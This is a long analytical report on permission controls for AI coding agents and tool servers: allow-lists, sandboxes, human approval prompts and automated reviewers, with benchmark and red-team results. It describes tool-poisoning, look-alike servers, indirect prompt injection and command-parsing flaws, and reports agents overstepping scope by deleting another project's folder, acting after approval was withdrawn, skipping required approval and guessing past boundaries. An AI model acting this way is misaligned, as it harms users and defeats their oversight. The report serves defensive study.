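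In the main experiments, the researchers approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. The solver's check therefore blocked nothing, and the improvement came from the model's skill at drafting narrow rules. Even without any changes, the initial rules brought the AgentDojo rate down to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, the rate fell to zero. Only 6% of proposed changes were expansions. A simpler defence that chose whole tools and ignored their arguments stopped fewer attacks and prevented more legitimate work, which is good evidence for rules that cover arguments as well as tools.

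Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Progent also can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task needs, such as one that persuades a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product over other valid choices.

Li and colleagues' system, Conleash, starts from approvals that the user has already given. In many hosts, a user who clicks "Always Allow" for a file-search tool while working on a sales project has also approved searches of the entire home directory. Conleash describes each call by four properties: where its input comes from (lᵢ), where its output goes (lₒ), whether the data are sensitive (τ), and what effects it has, such as reading or deleting (E). An earlier approval φ′ covers a new call φ only if the call stays inside it on all four:

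φ ⊑ φ′ ⇔ (lᵢ ⊑ lᵢ′) ∧ (lₒ ⊑ lₒ′) ∧ (τ ⊑ τ′) ∧ (E ⊑ E′)

The symbol ⊑ means "lies within", as a file lies within its folder and permission to read lies within permission to read and write. When a call falls outside every earlier approval, Conleash prompts the user again and offers several scopes, such as this file or this folder. Users can also set prohibitions that no approval overrides. Conleash tracks sensitive data from one call to the next, so a rule against emailing certain files still applies after the agent compresses them.

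Li and colleagues replayed 50 real sessions from six developers. In 291 of the 1,435 tool calls, the agent went beyond what the user had approved. Tool-level "Always Allow" caught none of these calls because it doesn't check arguments. Conleash caught 278. The researchers used Conleash's own definition to decide which calls went beyond the user's approval, so the result shows that the system applies its definition reliably, but not how many of the 291 calls would have harmed anyone.

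People seem willing to use such scopes. In a study with 16 participants, they gave a standing permission in 46.3% of decisions with Conleash and 13.3% with the ordinary buttons. The rule language still couldn't express some sensible rules, such as "never add external attendees to calendar events", which requires distinguishing a company's own email addresses from others. Conleash also relies on a language model to describe each call by the four properties. The check that follows is exact, but it can give the wrong answer if the description is wrong.

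The same difficulty appears in the wider research. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposals for permission systems that individual users can adjust. None fully achieved all three properties they looked for: little effort from the user, rules with a formal basis, and enforcement that gives the same answer every time. Exact rules take work to write, and systems that spare users this work usually have a model guess or interpret what the user wants.

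### Permissions for the server itself

The rules so far apply to calls the model proposes. They don't restrict the server once it is running, and a local server often has the same access to files and the network as the user who started it.

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) adapts the permission system of Android phones to this problem. Each server comes with a file listing the capabilities it needs, chosen from a vocabulary of 18, such as reading files, making outgoing connections or using the camera. The paper calls this file a manifest too, but it describes the server's access to the machine, not the tool definitions the model reads. When the server starts, the user specifies details such as which folder it may read and which web address it may contact. AgentBound then runs the server in a container, an isolated environment that starts with no privileges and receives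 only those the user has granted.

One malicious server in the paper poses as a connection to Google Maps. Its tool descriptions look innocent, but its code replaces Google's address with an attacker's. If the server ran in a container that permits connections only to Google's address, the firewall would block the connection to the attacker. Likewise, the user's calendar server could contact only the calendar service.

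Thousands of existing servers need these files. The researchers had language models draft them from the source code of 296 popular servers and sent 96 drafts to the developers for review. The developers who replied said 80.9% were correct as written. Running a server this way added 0.6 milliseconds on average. Wrong drafts are a bigger concern than this delay, because they may break a server or grant it access it doesn't need.

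AgentBound can't prevent a server from misusing access that it legitimately has. If the calendar service is malicious, the server can send it everything the agent supplies. Containers protect only against servers on the user's machine, since a remote server runs on a computer its operator controls.

### Broad rules and misread commands

Allow-lists are hardest to get right for the shell, the program that runs typed commands. For example, a rule allowing every command that begins with `python` lets the agent run any Python program, including one that deletes files, sends data or does almost anything else the user could do.

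Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one allow rule for Bash, a common shell, by June 2026. It says that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which Anthropic considers "essentially equivalent in practice" to allowing any command. It is unclear whether these two figures are shares of all active users, in which case nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that permitted almost anything, or only of users who had written rules, in which case about half did. The figures describe only Anthropic's customers, and Anthropic published them to support replacing most prompts with an automated reviewer, which disregards such broad rules.

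Users write broad allow-list rules largely for convenience. A rule for one exact command no longer matches when a file name changes, so the user replaces the changing part with an asterisk, and the rule then allows far more than the command that prompted it.

Even a careful rule can fail if the host reads a command differently from the shell. A single shell line can contain several commands, and some parts acquire their meaning only when the line runs. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* attributes most of the difficulty to interpreting the command, and less to the rules. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, had a flaw of this kind. The host recognised a command on the user's allow-list and approved the line without asking, but the shell also ran another command that the user had never approved. The security company Tracebit found the flaw within days of the product's launch in June 2025, and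 Google fixed it in version 0.1.14, according to TechRadar's *Google Gemini security flaw could have let anyone access systems*.

Even a perfect reading of a tool call's text would not fully reveal the call's effect. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, trace how details of a user's request are lost before it is enforced. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a particular summary to Alice. The agent's credential allows it to send mail, and the mail service checks only that the credential is valid. Every check succeeds, but none ensures that the agent sends that summary or sends it to Alice. Limits on individual agents can also allow more in total than the user wants. If a user wants one purchase and two agents each have permission to make one, they may buy two.

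Even permissions that exactly fit an agent's plan may be too broad, because the agent chose the plan. To report on a set of records, it could process them on the user's machine or send them to an outside analysis service. The second plan needs an outside connection that the task doesn't require. Wei and Xiong propose authorising effects for each task, such as which data may go to whom and how much money the agent may spend. They define this model formally but haven't measured it in use.

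### Narrower rules, deny rules and sandboxes

Supporters of allow-lists can answer that many broad rules are avoidable. Anthropic advises users to spell out both the program and the operation before any asterisk. A user can allow only commands that show a project's history by writing `git log *` instead of `git *`, which allows everything the version-control program Git can do. The host can also interpret commands cautiously. Claude Code splits a compound command into parts, requires each part to be allowed, and asks the user when it can't fully interpret the line. If the user chooses "don't ask again" for a compound command, it saves a separate rule for each part that needed approval. These measures address the kind of mismatch that affected Gemini CLI, but they require more rules and more prompts.

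Deny rules add a second safeguard because they override allow rules. Claude Code applies them even to a command nested inside a longer one. But a deny rule for a shell command also matches text, and there is usually more than one way to write the same operation. Anthropic therefore warns that such a rule covers the form the model usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

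In a sandbox, the operating system limits which files and network addresses a process can reach, whatever the command's text, and applies the same limits to every program that process starts. A user who has allowed all of Python then gives the agent access to the project folder and a few addresses instead of the whole machine. The University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code explains why an agent needs both rules and a sandbox. The agent can reach a file through the built-in file tools, which run inside the application, or through the shell and the programs it launches. A control on one route doesn't automatically cover the other, so a folder of login keys needs protection on both.

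The two layers protect each other only if they work independently. *ParseGap* (2026) found that in one version of Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent, a command that matched the user's allow rules ran without a sandbox, even though the user had selected read-only mode. With the sandbox active and no allow rules, none of 83 test cases left a lasting change to any file.

An agent in a sandbox can still misuse whatever the sandbox lets it access. For example, it can delete the project's own files or send the wrong data to a permitted address. The sandbox also doesn't protect against a harmful call to `create_event` on a remote server, because the call would affect the user's calendar, not the local disk.

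### Allow-lists in the six cases

A company's list of approved servers keeps out a look-alike publisher (case 1) if it identifies each server by its address or exact launch command. If it records only the name "calendar", an imitation installed under that name is approved too, much as the replaced command was in MCPoison. The list gives little help to people who choose their own servers, because they may add the imitation themselves.

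An allow rule for `create_event` doesn't check the tool's description, so a definition that changes after approval (case 2) or is hostile from the start (case 3) still reaches the model. The rules limit what the misled model can do next. In Invariant Labs' demonstration, the agent read a private login key, which a rule or sandbox blocking access to the key's folder would have prevented. Bühler and colleagues describe a similar attack, in which an altered description tells the agent to overwrite every file it reads and send the contents to an outside address. Read-only access prevents the overwriting, and a list of permitted addresses prevents the sending. These restrictions would not have stopped the attack in Microsoft's invoice example, because the agent put the stolen summary in an argument of the approved tool and sent it to the approved server. Only a rule about the content of that argument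 could have caught it.

If the server's code changes but the tool's definition does not (case 4), the call looks as reasonable as before, so the host allows it. A container can stop a local server from contacting a third party. For a remote server, the user can only limit the data in each call.

The evidence for allow-lists is strongest for hostile instructions in a tool's result (case 5), because Progent's benchmarks test this attack. If the title of a calendar invitation contains an instruction to email the user's documents to a stranger and no rule allows email, the host refuses the model's call. An allow-list does not stop an instruction that misuses a permitted tool with permitted arguments.

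Rules can also prevent the worst overeager actions (case 6). In one session that Li and colleagues replayed, an agent working in one project's folder deleted another project's folder, and Conleash flagged the deletion because the user's approval covered only the first project. The unwanted travel time and the extra dental check-up are harder to prevent, because the agent books them with an allowed tool and plausible arguments. The user could mark `create_event` as "ask" and decide on each appointment when the agent proposes it. Participants chose "ask" for most of their rules in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026).

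## The case for asking a person before each action

A user who marks `create_event` as "ask" sees each call before it runs, with its title and time filled in, and can check it against what they wanted.

Often only the user knows what they want the agent to do. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that users' requests are too vague for a model to check actions against. "Fix this bug" doesn't settle which files the agent may change. A better model would guess more accurately, but it still couldn't know a preference the user never expressed. The paper cites a study of underspecified software tasks in which letting the agent ask questions raised success by up to 74%. Those were clarifying questions, not permission prompts, so the result is better evidence that users have the missing information than that approval works. The paper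 also argues from current practice, since 15 of the 21 agent products it examined in April 2026 asked for approval at run time. That argument is weaker now that Claude Code, on several of its plans, starts in a mode where a second model reviews actions instead of the user.

Some actions also can't be undone. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Where the reports showed whether the user could recover, 40% of the harms were permanent (23% were total losses and 17% partial). People probably report disasters more often than small mishaps, so the share in everyday use may be lower. Still, a prompt takes only seconds to answer, and some harms, such as the leak of a password, can't be reversed.

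Approval can also establish who was responsible for an action. If an agent sends a customer's details to the wrong person, the company can check whether an employee approved the call or a setting allowed it automatically. Codex can log which of these happened, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, though the logging is off by default. Other products make it harder to tell. Michael and Roesner set a tool in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval" and found that Claude sometimes went ahead without asking, in one case to create an email draft. A person can fairly be held responsible for a call only if the prompt showed them what it would do.

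### What the person would have to see and know

In principle, approval can reach all six failure cases, because the person judges the call itself, whatever led the model to propose it.

To catch a look-alike publisher (case 1), the user must see the server's address, not just the tool's name and logo, and know the real company's address.

A changed or poisoned definition (cases 2 and 3) does harm mostly through the calls the model then proposes, so the person can catch it by reading the arguments in full. In Microsoft's finance example, the analyst would have to notice the attached invoice summary and realise that a question about one supplier doesn't need it. If the definition steers the agent towards a different tool, such as one that reads files, that call needs separate approval.

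Changed server code (case 4) is the hardest, because the call looks normal and the host can't show what a remote server does with the data. The person can judge only whether they would mind the server's operator having it. With a local program, the host could ask when the program tries to access something sensitive. YoloFS, the experimental file system by Zhong and colleagues, does this for commands the agent runs. If a build script tries to read a login key, the user sees a request naming that file, even if the command looked harmless.

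When a tool's result contains hostile instructions (case 5), the user has to see where the data would go and recognise that they never asked to send it there. Approval works best for overeager actions (case 6). A user who sees a request to book a dental check-up six months away knows they asked for only one appointment. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, found that people who work with coding agents already look for this kind of mismatch. Of 107 survey respondents, 67.3% were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task. The researchers recommend that prompts separate what the agent may do from what the user intended.

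### A sound approval, step by step

Suppose `create_event` now also accepts a list of guests, and the user asks the agent to arrange a budget review with Ana and Ben.

1. The model proposes the call, and the host pauses before sending `tools/call`. The agent-building software described in LangChain's *human in the loop* saves the state of the run at this point so that it can resume later.

2. The host resolves the call, replacing nicknames, relative dates and shortened file paths with the actual values.

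3. It shows the person the result, including the destination and the likely effect:

```
Tool      create_event
Server    calendar.example.com
Title     Budget review
Time      Thursday 15:00
Guests    ana@example.com, ben@example.com
Effect    Adds one event and emails two invitations
Undo      You can delete the event but not recall the emails
```

4. The person answers. LangChain lets them approve the call, edit its arguments, or reject it with feedback for the agent. After an edit, the approval covers the edited call. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users distinguish between refusing one action and refusing the whole approach, since an agent that hears only "no" may try a variation.

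5. The host records the call, the decision and the time, as the research system *ClawGuard* (2026) does. If nobody answers before a time limit, *ClawGuard* blocks the call.

6. Just before sending, the host compares the outgoing call with the one the person approved. If they match, it sends the call and marks the approval as used.

### Why an approval must match one call and expire

Many weak designs fail because they don't tie the approval to a specific action. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) compares two rules for an agent that sends email. Under the first, Alice's approval permits the next email, whatever it contains. If a planted instruction makes the agent email her private data before it sends her reply, the system allows that email and then blocks the reply because the approval has been used. Under the second rule, Alice approves the email's exact arguments, so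 the planted email can pass only if it is identical to her reply.

The budget review's guest list could change in two ways after the user approves it. First, the arguments might change, perhaps because another part of the program adds a third address. A host that stored a hash of the approved arguments would detect this. Second, the membership of a mailing list might change. For example, the user might approve an invitation to `budget-team@example.com`, and a colleague might then add ten outside contractors to that list. The arguments and their hash would stay the same, but the invitation would reach people the user never considered. To catch this, the host must also record who was on the list at approval and check again before sending. The user might also withdraw the approval before the invitation is sent.

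Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, combines these checks into one test. Slightly simplified, an approval J justifies a call only if

Valid(J) = Live ∧ Current ∧ Ready ∧ Bound ∧ Eligible

- Live: nobody has withdrawn the approval, and it names this exact effect.
- Current: the facts behind it, such as the list's membership, still hold.
- Ready: any earlier step it depends on has finished.
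- Bound: the call about to run is the one the person approved.
- Eligible: nobody has cancelled this run or replaced it with another.

A single approval has to pass all five checks. For example, a user might approve the invitation when the event is at version 7, approve it again after the event changes to version 8, and then withdraw the second approval. A service that checked separately for a live approval and for an approval of version 8 would accept the first approval for one check and the second for the other, although no live approval covers version 8.

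Expiry matters most when one service holds the approval and another carries out the action, because a withdrawal takes time to travel between them. Santos-Grueiro's system, CommitGate, issues a single-use permit with lifetime τ for the exact call. If each service's clock is within ε of the true time, the permit can be used until at most τ + 2ε after issue. With clocks accurate to one second, a 60-second permit cannot be used more than 62 seconds after issue. A withdrawal during that period may come too late, so a short lifetime limits the damage, but it also makes slow, legitimate calls fail. The permits in *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent permissions, also work only once, and a call uses up its permit even if the tool fails. This is sensible because a calendar server, for example, may have emailed the guests before it reported an error.

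These failures have occurred in real products. Santos-Grueiro examined 17 patched flaws in Cursor, Claude Code and OpenClaw, another agent. In 12, the product did something the approval hadn't covered, such as running an approved command in a different folder. In the other five, the approval stayed valid after something it depended on changed, such as the contents of a script. MCPoison follows the same pattern as those five.

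The model can't be relied on to notice such changes. In one of Santos-Grueiro's experiments, the prompt told agents to act only while their approval and its conditions held, and the researcher then changed the approval or a condition partway through the task. Without notice of the change, an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol finished the task without authority in 25 of 36 runs, and one using Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 30. With notice, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one run and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in none. In 14 of the 36 runs, the agent's own tools could have revealed the change, but GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in eight of them. Checking the approval and its conditions at the moment of the write stops all such actions by design, and in CommitGate this check added less than a millisecond on average.

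### The choices in designing a prompt

Wang and colleagues sort approval systems along six dimensions. The examples describe the products as the researchers found them in April 2026. IsolateGPT, ACE and RTBAS are research systems.

| Dimension | Main options, with an example of each |
|---|---|
| What the user approves | One command (Claude Code); a batch of related actions (IsolateGPT); a plan (ACE); a set of code changes (Devin); wider permissions (Gemini CLI) |
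| Granularity | Each command (Manus); each tool call (LangChain); each plan (Devin); a whole session (Copilot CLI); varying with risk (RTBAS) |
| Trigger | Every action (Gemini CLI's restricted mode); leaving a sandbox (Codex); high estimated risk (RTBAS); a dangerous pattern (Claude Code's blocklist); the user's rules (Copilot CLI); the agent's low confidence (Microsoft Agent Framework) |
| Response options | Yes or no (ChatGPT Actions); yes or no, with the answer remembered (Claude Code); approve, edit or reject (LangChain); approve with comments (Devin) |
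| Limiting fatigue | "Always allow" (Manus); automatic approval inside a sandbox (Codex); risk screening (RTBAS); one decision per plan (ACE); no prompts at all (Cursor's Auto-Run) |
| Information shown | A bare question (ChatGPT Actions); the raw command (Claude Code); the command with its risks (RTBAS); the changed lines of a file (Devin); an outline of the plan (ACE) |

Prompts are most informative for the less common approvals, such as those for plans and file changes. Most everyday prompts are for a single command and show little beyond its text. Wang and colleagues also point out that each "always allow" permanently widens what the agent may do, and few products help the user narrow it again.

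### Every action, a plan, a boundary or a risk

Claude Code's Manual mode comes closest to asking before every action. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it lets the agent read files freely but stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. The user sees each action with its actual arguments. The drawback is frequent interruption. Wang and colleagues estimate that one request to reorganise a program's login code can trigger dozens of prompts, and people tire of reading them.

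ACE instead asks for one decision on an abstract plan. Devin, a coding agent from Cognition, has the user approve a plan at the start and review the code at the end. A person can think properly about one plan, and do so before the agent has read any hostile invitation. But a plan that includes "invite the budget team" may not specify the addresses, and approval protects the user only if the host enforces the plan. Users may also want checkpoints during the task. Salerno and colleagues cite a study of 48 people who preferred them to a single confirmation at the end.

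By default, Codex can edit files and run commands in the project folder without asking, but it needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network. Wang and colleagues report Anthropic's figure that a similar arrangement cut Claude Code's approval prompts by 84%. The sandbox boundary is a poor guide to harm, because an agent can destroy a week of unsaved work inside the folder without a prompt, while a harmless download triggers one. For outside tools, Codex always asks for approval if the server has marked the tool as destructive. This safeguard depends on the server labelling tools such as `delete_event` accurately.

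RTBAS estimates each action's risk and asks a person only about those it rates as dangerous. Wang and colleagues report that it stopped all targeted attacks in its tests while reducing the agent's usefulness by 2%. They consider it the most promising design, but nobody had put it into a product. The person never sees an action that the system wrongly rates as safe, so the protection depends on how accurate the estimates are.

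For reversible actions, the host can let the agent work and request approval afterwards. YoloFS holds back every change to the user's files until the user reviews and accepts the combined result. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it, about 99% of the time, and with fewer interruptions. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents detected and undid the damage themselves in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. This seems a better use of a person's attention than approving commands one at a time, since the user judges actual effects. It doesn't help with actions that can't be undone, such as emailing an invitation, which still need approval first.

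### Limits that careful reading can't remove

Even an attentive person can judge only what the host displays. A long argument may not fit in the prompt, and if the host cuts it short, the user approves text they haven't seen. In one of the flaws Santos-Grueiro lists, the displayed command left out some of its arguments. The host can show the full text on request, but a long argument is tedious to read.

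A prompt to run a script may show the whole command and still reveal very little. If the command runs a project's setup script, the prompt shows the script's name, and the person who accepts it authorises everything inside, including code from other packages. Zhong and colleagues found that uninformative prompts were a factor in 31 of their 290 reports. Better wording can't fully fix this, because the host often can't determine what a command will do until it runs.

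Other effects appear only over several calls. An agent might read a confidential budget, copy its main figures into an event's description, and later share the calendar with a supplier. A person approving these steps one at a time, perhaps an hour apart, could find each one reasonable. *Agenra* therefore keeps a limit on the total number of sends, separate from the approval of each one. A prompt could also list what the agent has already read and sent, but the user would have more to read each time.

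Finally, the user may not be there to ask. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes asking before every file write and shell command as a safe default, but says it prevents users from starting a large task and walking away. Overnight jobs and automated software tests run with no user present. Claude Code has a mode for such runs that blocks anything the user hasn't allowed in advance, and Codex can work inside its sandbox with prompts switched off. In both, the protection comes entirely from rules and isolation. A host could instead save its state and wait until morning for an answer, but the task would stall, and the facts behind the pending call might change in the meantime.

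## The case for an automated reviewer in place of most prompts

A second model can answer permission requests while the user is asleep. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer such a reviewer in their coding agents. The reviewer checks most risky actions, and people decide only a few.

The main argument of *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, an OpenAI paper by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), is that frequent prompts make users less safe even when they are awake to answer them. Some users switch the prompts off, some write rules that allow almost anything, and others approve commands they haven't understood. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. Anthropic also cites a trial in which its automated reviewer caught far more of the dangerous commands than paid human testers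 did, and a comparison of production sessions that favoured the reviewer.

The strength of this case depends on what the user would otherwise do. A reviewer that catches most dangerous actions is a clear improvement for someone who has turned prompts off, but Anthropic concedes that switching to one is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every prompt carefully.

An automated reviewer can also consider context that a fixed rule leaves out. For example, a rule that allows the upload command permits uploading code to a team's private repository, which is routine, and to a public one, which may leak the code. But the reviewer is less consistent than a rule, because a model can misjudge a call or reach a different decision on the same call another day.

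### How auto mode reviews a call

Claude Code's version is called auto mode. As Anthropic first described it in March 2026, the host sorts each proposed call into one of three tiers:

- Tier 1 covers built-in tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files, and calls that match the user's own allow rules. These run without review.
- Tier 2 covers edits to files inside the project folder. These also run without review, because the user can inspect and reverse them through version control.
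- Tier 3 covers everything else, including shell commands, web requests and outside tools. The reviewer, which Anthropic calls a classifier, checks each of these calls.

Auto mode suspends very broad allow rules, such as a rule that allows every Python command, so the commands they cover still go to the reviewer. The rules stay in the user's settings and apply again when the user leaves auto mode. Anthropic admits that its list of such rules is bound to be incomplete.

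Suppose a user asks the agent to read some meeting notes, update the agenda in the project folder and put the next meeting in the calendar. Auto mode would handle the calls like this:

1. The agent reads the notes. This is a tier 1 call, and it runs.
2. The agent edits the agenda file. This is a tier 2 call, and it runs.
3. The agent proposes `create_event`. The tool comes from an outside server and the user has no allow rule for it, so the call goes to the reviewer. A fast first stage answers with a single token, block or allow. The user asked for the event, so the answer should be "allow".
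4. The agent finds an outside address in the notes and proposes `share_calendar` with that address. The first stage flags the call. A second stage examines the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and should conclude that the user never asked to share anything. The host blocks the call and tells the agent why.

The first stage has instructions to block when in doubt, and the second clears most of its false alarms. Most calls pass the first stage, so the host runs the slower reasoning only occasionally.

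Anthropic supplies more than twenty rules for blocking actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, trust unknown code or services, or interfere with shared systems or other people's work. Exceptions allow routine steps such as installing software the project already lists. Anthropic says that the reviewer by default trusts only the working folder and the online repositories already linked to it, and that a company can add its own services to that list.

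Other instructions cover how the reviewer should interpret the user's words. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and "Can we fix this?" doesn't give permission to make changes. The reviewer must also judge a command by what it would do, however it looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer considers the script's contents. This helps with the prompts that show a person only a script's name, but only when the agent wrote the script during the session.

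### What the reviewer sees

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The host removes the agent's prose because the reasoning that led the agent to a bad action might also lead the reviewer to approve it. In Anthropic's tests, a reviewer that also received the prose and the tool results caught fewer overeager actions. A reviewer that received only the tool calls missed the fewest overeager actions, but it blocked things the user had plainly requested.

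The host removes tool results from the reviewer's input mainly to protect the reviewer from indirect prompt injection (case 5). Hostile instructions in a calendar invitation can mislead the agent, but they never reach the reviewer, which sees only the agent's attempt to send private data to a stranger. A separate check scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to any that look hostile. An attack must therefore get past the scan, mislead the agent, and produce a call that looks legitimate to the reviewer.

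The reviewer loses some useful information this way. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job 4812, the number should have come from an earlier tool result, so the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked it up correctly, picked somebody else's job or made the number up. Anthropic accepts this loss to protect against injection. The reviewer also can't detect changed code on a remote server (case 4), any more than a person can.

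The main agent sometimes starts other agents, called subagents, to do part of a task. To a subagent, the main agent's instructions look like a user's request, so everything in them would seem authorised. Auto mode therefore reviews the task when the main agent hands it over, while it can still compare the task with the user's original words. It then reviews the subagent's actions when the work comes back.

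After a block, the agent can look for a safer way to continue. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, the host stops and returns the decision to the user. In an automated run with no user to ask, the host ends the session. These limits stop a misled agent from trying variations until one gets through. Mistaken blocks are tolerable because most require only another attempt.

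### The first error rates

Anthropic tested the March version on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

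The second stage makes auto mode usable, because the first stage alone would needlessly block about one in twelve calls (8.5%). But adding the second stage also more than doubles the number of overeager actions that get through.

The 17% figure is the most relevant to everyday accidents but also the least certain. It represents about nine misses in 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Even that range assumes that the 52 actions are typical. Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any overeager action that nobody noticed.

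In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user said "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. In other cases, it treated one earlier approval as covering a similar action. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

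### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI released its own reviewer, Auto-review, in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex stays in the same sandbox, with the same limits on files and network access. The only change is who answers when the agent asks to go beyond those limits.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox handled 9,280 without review. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user in manual mode, but auto-review approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative after four of the refusals and stopped to ask a person after three. OpenAI puts the reduction in interruptions across its internal use at roughly 200-fold.

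In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. The second figure falls to 90.2% when the test also includes destructive deletions and data tampering, although OpenAI considers most of the additional misses too minor to matter. Auto-review also approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved, so it rarely blocks actions users would allow. But those users may have clicked without reading, so the figure doesn't measure whether the approvals were right.

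OpenAI's reviewer reads shortened tool results and can run read-only commands to check facts. This gives it evidence that Anthropic's reviewer lacks, but also exposes it to hostile text. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee of security. It also never sees what happens inside the sandbox.

### Two outside tests for Anthropic

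Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic brought in two outside organisations to attack it. Anthropic published both sets of results itself, in its August announcement of the change.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks and withheld others. Anthropic then improved the reviewer, mainly by giving it more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public. Across both sets of attacks, the share it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

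Anthropic had seen some of those attacks while making the improvements, so the attacks Apollo withheld are the better test. On these, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version missed 12% of this set too, the new one would miss about 8%, so most of the improvement seems to hold for unfamiliar attacks. Anthropic warns that the 7% doesn't apply to ordinary use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The announcement also doesn't include how many harmless actions the stricter reviewer blocked.

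Anthropic commissioned the second test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios ten times each against several agents. An attack counted as successful if it would have done irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaking sensitive data or committing fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 42 (5.83%) succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review.

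This result is weaker evidence for auto mode than it seems, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even without a reviewer, which left the reviewer almost nothing to catch. The Codex figures are better evidence that a reviewer helps. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when it ran with full access and no reviewer, and the combination of Auto-review and the sandbox cut that rate by about two-thirds.

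Zero successes also don't prove that the true success rate is zero. Ten repeats of one scenario aren't independent tests, and counting only the 72 scenarios, a true rate of up to about 4% would be consistent with the result. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the test doesn't show what an attacker could achieve by adapting them to auto mode. The test also doesn't cover the safeguards in each company's own browser extension, or the new version of Auto-review that OpenAI released shortly before Anthropic published the results.

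The day after the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison accepted that a reviewer is better than constant prompts but wanted more independent confirmation of the injection result. Willison doubted that any reviewer could catch malicious code hidden in a third-party package that the agent had an ordinary reason to install. He preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

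### When the request is ambiguous

Anthropic warned at launch that auto mode might allow risky actions when the user's intent was unclear. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested that weakness in April with AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 tasks. The tasks involve cancelling computing jobs, restarting services, and deleting stored files or branches (separate lines of work in a code repository). The requests vary in how precisely they name the target, how many items they could cover and how much is at stake. Permitted and forbidden targets appear together, so an agent asked about "my stale job for ticket 4812" might also find a colleague's job with a very similar name.

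Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 went beyond what the benchmark's answer key allowed, and auto mode let 115 of them through, a miss rate of 81.0%. Auto mode raised the share of tasks completed safely only to 32.8%, from 29.7% in runs without permission checks.

Part of the problem was in tier 2. The simulated storage service kept its records in a file inside the project folder, and the agent often edited that file when it couldn't find the proper command. Auto mode doesn't review such edits, so all 51 that were out of scope went through. On a real storage service, editing a local file wouldn't delete anything, so the benchmark probably overstates this gap for most users. But some teams control live systems through files in the project folder, and version control can't undo the effects of a bad edit once the system has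 acted on it.

The reviewer also did badly on the actions it saw. It allowed 64 of 91 out-of-scope actions (70.3%) and blocked 22 of 69 legitimate ones (31.9%). Its decisions seemed to depend more on how many items an action affected than on who owned them. It often blocked a command that affected many items but allowed one that deleted a single item belonging to someone else. Ji and colleagues caution that the mix of tasks explains part of this pattern.

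The 81.0% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because Anthropic measured accidents in its employees' real work, while Ji and colleagues built a stress test in which nearly every task has a tempting wrong answer. Another model, Claude Opus, labelled the actions, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44 of them.

Agents often get into this position when their instructions are vague. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode on harmless but underspecified requests to manage software systems. Depending on the agent and model, 55.8% to 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary. The agents rarely failed or stopped because a request was vague. They guessed instead, and signs that a mistake would have wide effects did little to deter them.

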